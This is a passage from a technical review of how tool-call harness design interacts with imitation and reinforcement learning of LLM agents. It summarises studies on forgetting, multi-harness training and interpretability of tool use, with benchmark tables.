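| Reasoning Gym, mini-SWE-agent | 58.7% | 57.1% | 59.9% |
| Reasoning Gym, Goose | 24.6% | 26.8% | 28.7% |
| Reasoning Gym, Aider | 20.8% | 2.4% | 22.0% |

Reinforcement learning never lowered scores in another harness below their untrained level. But the difference between reinforcement learning and imitation was large only on Aider. The losses from imitation on MedAgentBench were smaller than their margins of error, and the researchers didn't run reinforcement learning on BFCL, where imitation had lowered scores the most.

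Reinforcement learning also did little for some of the other harnesses. Training that raised success by 24 points with text commands raised it by only 1 point with native calls and not at all in Terminus-2, which the untrained model could barely operate. But when a student model had already learned all three harnesses by imitation, reinforcement learning through Terminus-2 alone raised its success with native calls from 56.4% to 66.9%. These results fit the view that better task knowledge carries over only to harnesses the model can already use.

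In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), Kim, Choi and colleagues found that gains from reinforcement learning don't always carry over to a new call format. They trained agents on household tasks in a text-based world, then regrouped its 13 tools into 5. The call `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. Agents trained in a minimal harness, with one-line tool descriptions and no hints, performed drastically worse after the change. Agents trained in more informative harnesses adapted better, perhaps partly because those harnesses list the tools valid at each step. An agent can lose what training added without falling below its untrained level, so this result is consistent with the table above.

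Several differences between imitation and reinforcement learning could explain the contrast, and no experiment has yet separated them for changes of harness.

One hypothesis is that a model forgets less when it learns from its own attempts. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's output probabilities on the new task. It measures this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

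Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)),

where p and q are the probabilities that two versions of a model give to each output y. The divergence is zero when the versions agree. Reinforcement learning reached the same performance with a smaller divergence, probably because it adjusts the odds of answers the model already gives. Imitation pushes the model towards the recorded answer even if its own was equally good. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) adds that imitation also causes much less forgetting when the model being trained writes fresh examples for every pass through the data.

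The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, could also explain the collapse. Lee and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained a small model to learn from a larger one, varying the learning rate and the source of the training text separately. At the lower of two rates, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11 to 14 points, and which model had written the text made little difference. However, the lower rate is the one Lee and colleagues used for imitation, so the learning rate alone may not explain the collapse, although a safe rate depends on the model and the data.

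The two methods also train on different text. The recordings used for imitation include the harness's messages, while reinforcement learning trained the model only on text it had written. Learning to predict one harness's messages might strengthen habits specific to that harness. A fair test of all these hypotheses would train models by both methods to the same score in one harness, changing one difference between the methods at a time, and then compare the models' scores in the other harnesses.

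### Training on several harnesses

Imitation training on all three call formats prevented the damage on BFCL and gave the best score in every trained format. The mixture of formats matters even when the number of examples stays the same. On MedAgentBench, training on 108 text-command examples gave a score of 47.3% with text commands and 21.8% with native calls. Spreading the same number of examples over three harnesses gave 43.8% and 36.9%, respectively.

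Training on the other three harnesses had a less consistent effect on the fourth. Success with it rose from about 50% to 68.7% on MedAgentBench, stayed level on BFCL and fell from 20.8% to 13.1% on Reasoning Gym. Training on three harnesses evidently doesn't teach a general ability to use new ones.

Developers already vary formats when they train models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models trained on all nine combinations of three ways to present tools and three ways to write calls.

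Reinforcement learning through several harnesses has produced smaller gains. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen3-8B model already trained by imitation and trained it further on stored attempts from four coding harnesses. One version compared each attempt with others at the same task in the same harness, and a second compared it with attempts at that task in all four. On average across the training harnesses, the first version gained 0.48 points and the second gained 0.77. In a fifth harness, their scores changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

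By contrast, the best and worst training harnesses differed by 7.13 points. The harness also affected how often the model searched, edited or ran tests. Even between the two most similar harnesses, these frequencies differed at least 59 times as much as they did before and after training.

This comparison doesn't show that training on several harnesses is useless, because the study has no model trained on only one. Its models solved only about 6% of the problems, so a gain of 0.77 points is a relative improvement of roughly one-seventh. The 7.13 points also include differences between the harnesses' tools, which practice would not remove.

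Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-S*, obtained larger gains in November by using other harnesses only where the usual one failed. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task eight times in its ordinary harness. If every attempt fails, it tries the task once in each of eight modified versions of that harness, and learns from these attempts instead. All of the scores below come from the ordinary harness, on AppWorld with Qwen3.5-4B:

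| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| Reinforcement learning in the ordinary harness | 49.0% |
| The same, with extra attempts after failures | 51.9% |
| Fixed mixture with Claude Code | 46.7% |
| Fixed mixture with four modified harnesses | 47.8% |
| Harness-S | 56.9% |

Extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain, so the model must have kept some of what it learned in the modified harnesses. In one example, it reset a Venmo password during training and later reset an Amazon password in the ordinary harness. A model trained without the modified harnesses failed at the Amazon task.

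The fixed mixtures did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on AppWorld and a database benchmark, and slightly better on coding tasks. Variety seems to help most when it produces a success that the model could not otherwise learn from. The modified harnesses connect to the environment in the same way as the ordinary one, so this is a weaker test of new call formats than BFCL. Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained model in two other agent harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, where it beat the models trained in other ways but scored lower than in its own harness.

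### Looking for the two competences inside the network

Scores can show that training affects two abilities differently, but not that a network stores them in different places. Researchers have looked for this separation directly, though mostly in tasks simpler than tool use.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied relations between words, such as opposites, in four Llama and Qwen models. The models received the same relation as a list of English examples, as a list in French or Spanish, or as multiple-choice questions. The researchers looked at *attention heads*, the units in a network that carry information from one part of the text to another. They searched for two kinds:

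- Heads that cause the answer. The researchers copied a head's output from a clear prompt into a scrambled one and measured whether the right answer became more likely.
- Heads that represent the relation in any format. Their outputs are similar for prompts about opposites, whether the prompts are lists or multiple-choice questions.

In all four models, the top five heads that cause answers and the top five that represent the relation did not overlap. The outputs of the heads that cause answers also depended strongly on format. In one test, the researchers took head outputs from multiple-choice prompts about opposites and added them to a model as it completed "salty". Adding outputs from the heads that cause answers raised the probability of an opening bracket, a feature of multiple-choice questions, by 53 percentage points, while adding those from the heads that represent the relation raised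 the probability of "sweet" by 35.

A network can therefore represent a relation independently of format and still produce its answers mainly through format-dependent parts. This is what one would expect if knowledge of a task were separate from skill with its interface. But choosing the opposite of a word is very different from carrying out a user's request, and these models had not gone through harness training.

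Work on tool use gives less clear results. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's internal activity over a few requests for each tool. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to the model's activity switched Qwen3-4B's call to the chosen tool in 71% of pairs, so something like a choice of tool exists before the model writes the call. In some models without instruction training, the researchers could also identify the right tool from this activity even though the models wrote calls badly. This could be task knowledge without interface skill, but a separate program that read only the request identified the tool about as well, so the activity may reflect only what the request is about. The same method failed to change the output format.

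*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) describes a signal that makes a model call a tool less often. A signal extracted from Markdown text suppressed 63.9% of calls when the model was using JSON, but one extracted from JSON suppressed only 15.5% when it was using Markdown. The decision to use a tool seems partly shared between formats and partly specific to each.

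If knowledge of a task is at least partly separate from skill with its interface, training a model on one format might hide its ability to use others without erasing it. Experiments on forgetting show that knowledge of facts can be hidden in this way. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. Brief training on half of the old examples also brought back accuracy on the other half, so most of the knowledge must still have been there.

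Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how this can happen. In their simplified model, the network looks up each fact with a list of numbers,

k = √α·μ + √(1−α)·e,

where μ is the same for every fact, e is particular to one, and α sets how much the facts have in common. The particular parts are nearly unrelated, so the overlap between any two facts is about α. Every update for a new fact therefore also shifts all the old ones in the same direction, by an amount proportional to α. The shift favours the kind of answer that the new facts have, and hides the old answers while leaving the differences between them intact.

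Training on a single call format might do the same. Suppose a model scores the opening of a JSON call at 5 and the opening of a native call at 2, and writes whichever scores higher. If training on native calls adds 4 to the native score everywhere, the native opening scores 6 and the model writes it even in a harness that needs JSON. What the model would have written inside the JSON call could still be unchanged.

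Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. Researchers could try the same operation on the BFCL model that fell to 0.1% in JSON. If its JSON score recovered without any new examples, the training had only hidden the skill. If it didn't, the skill might be lost or hidden in a more complicated way. Palit and colleagues also found that longer training slowly and permanently erodes individual facts, so the test would have to cover models at several stages of training.
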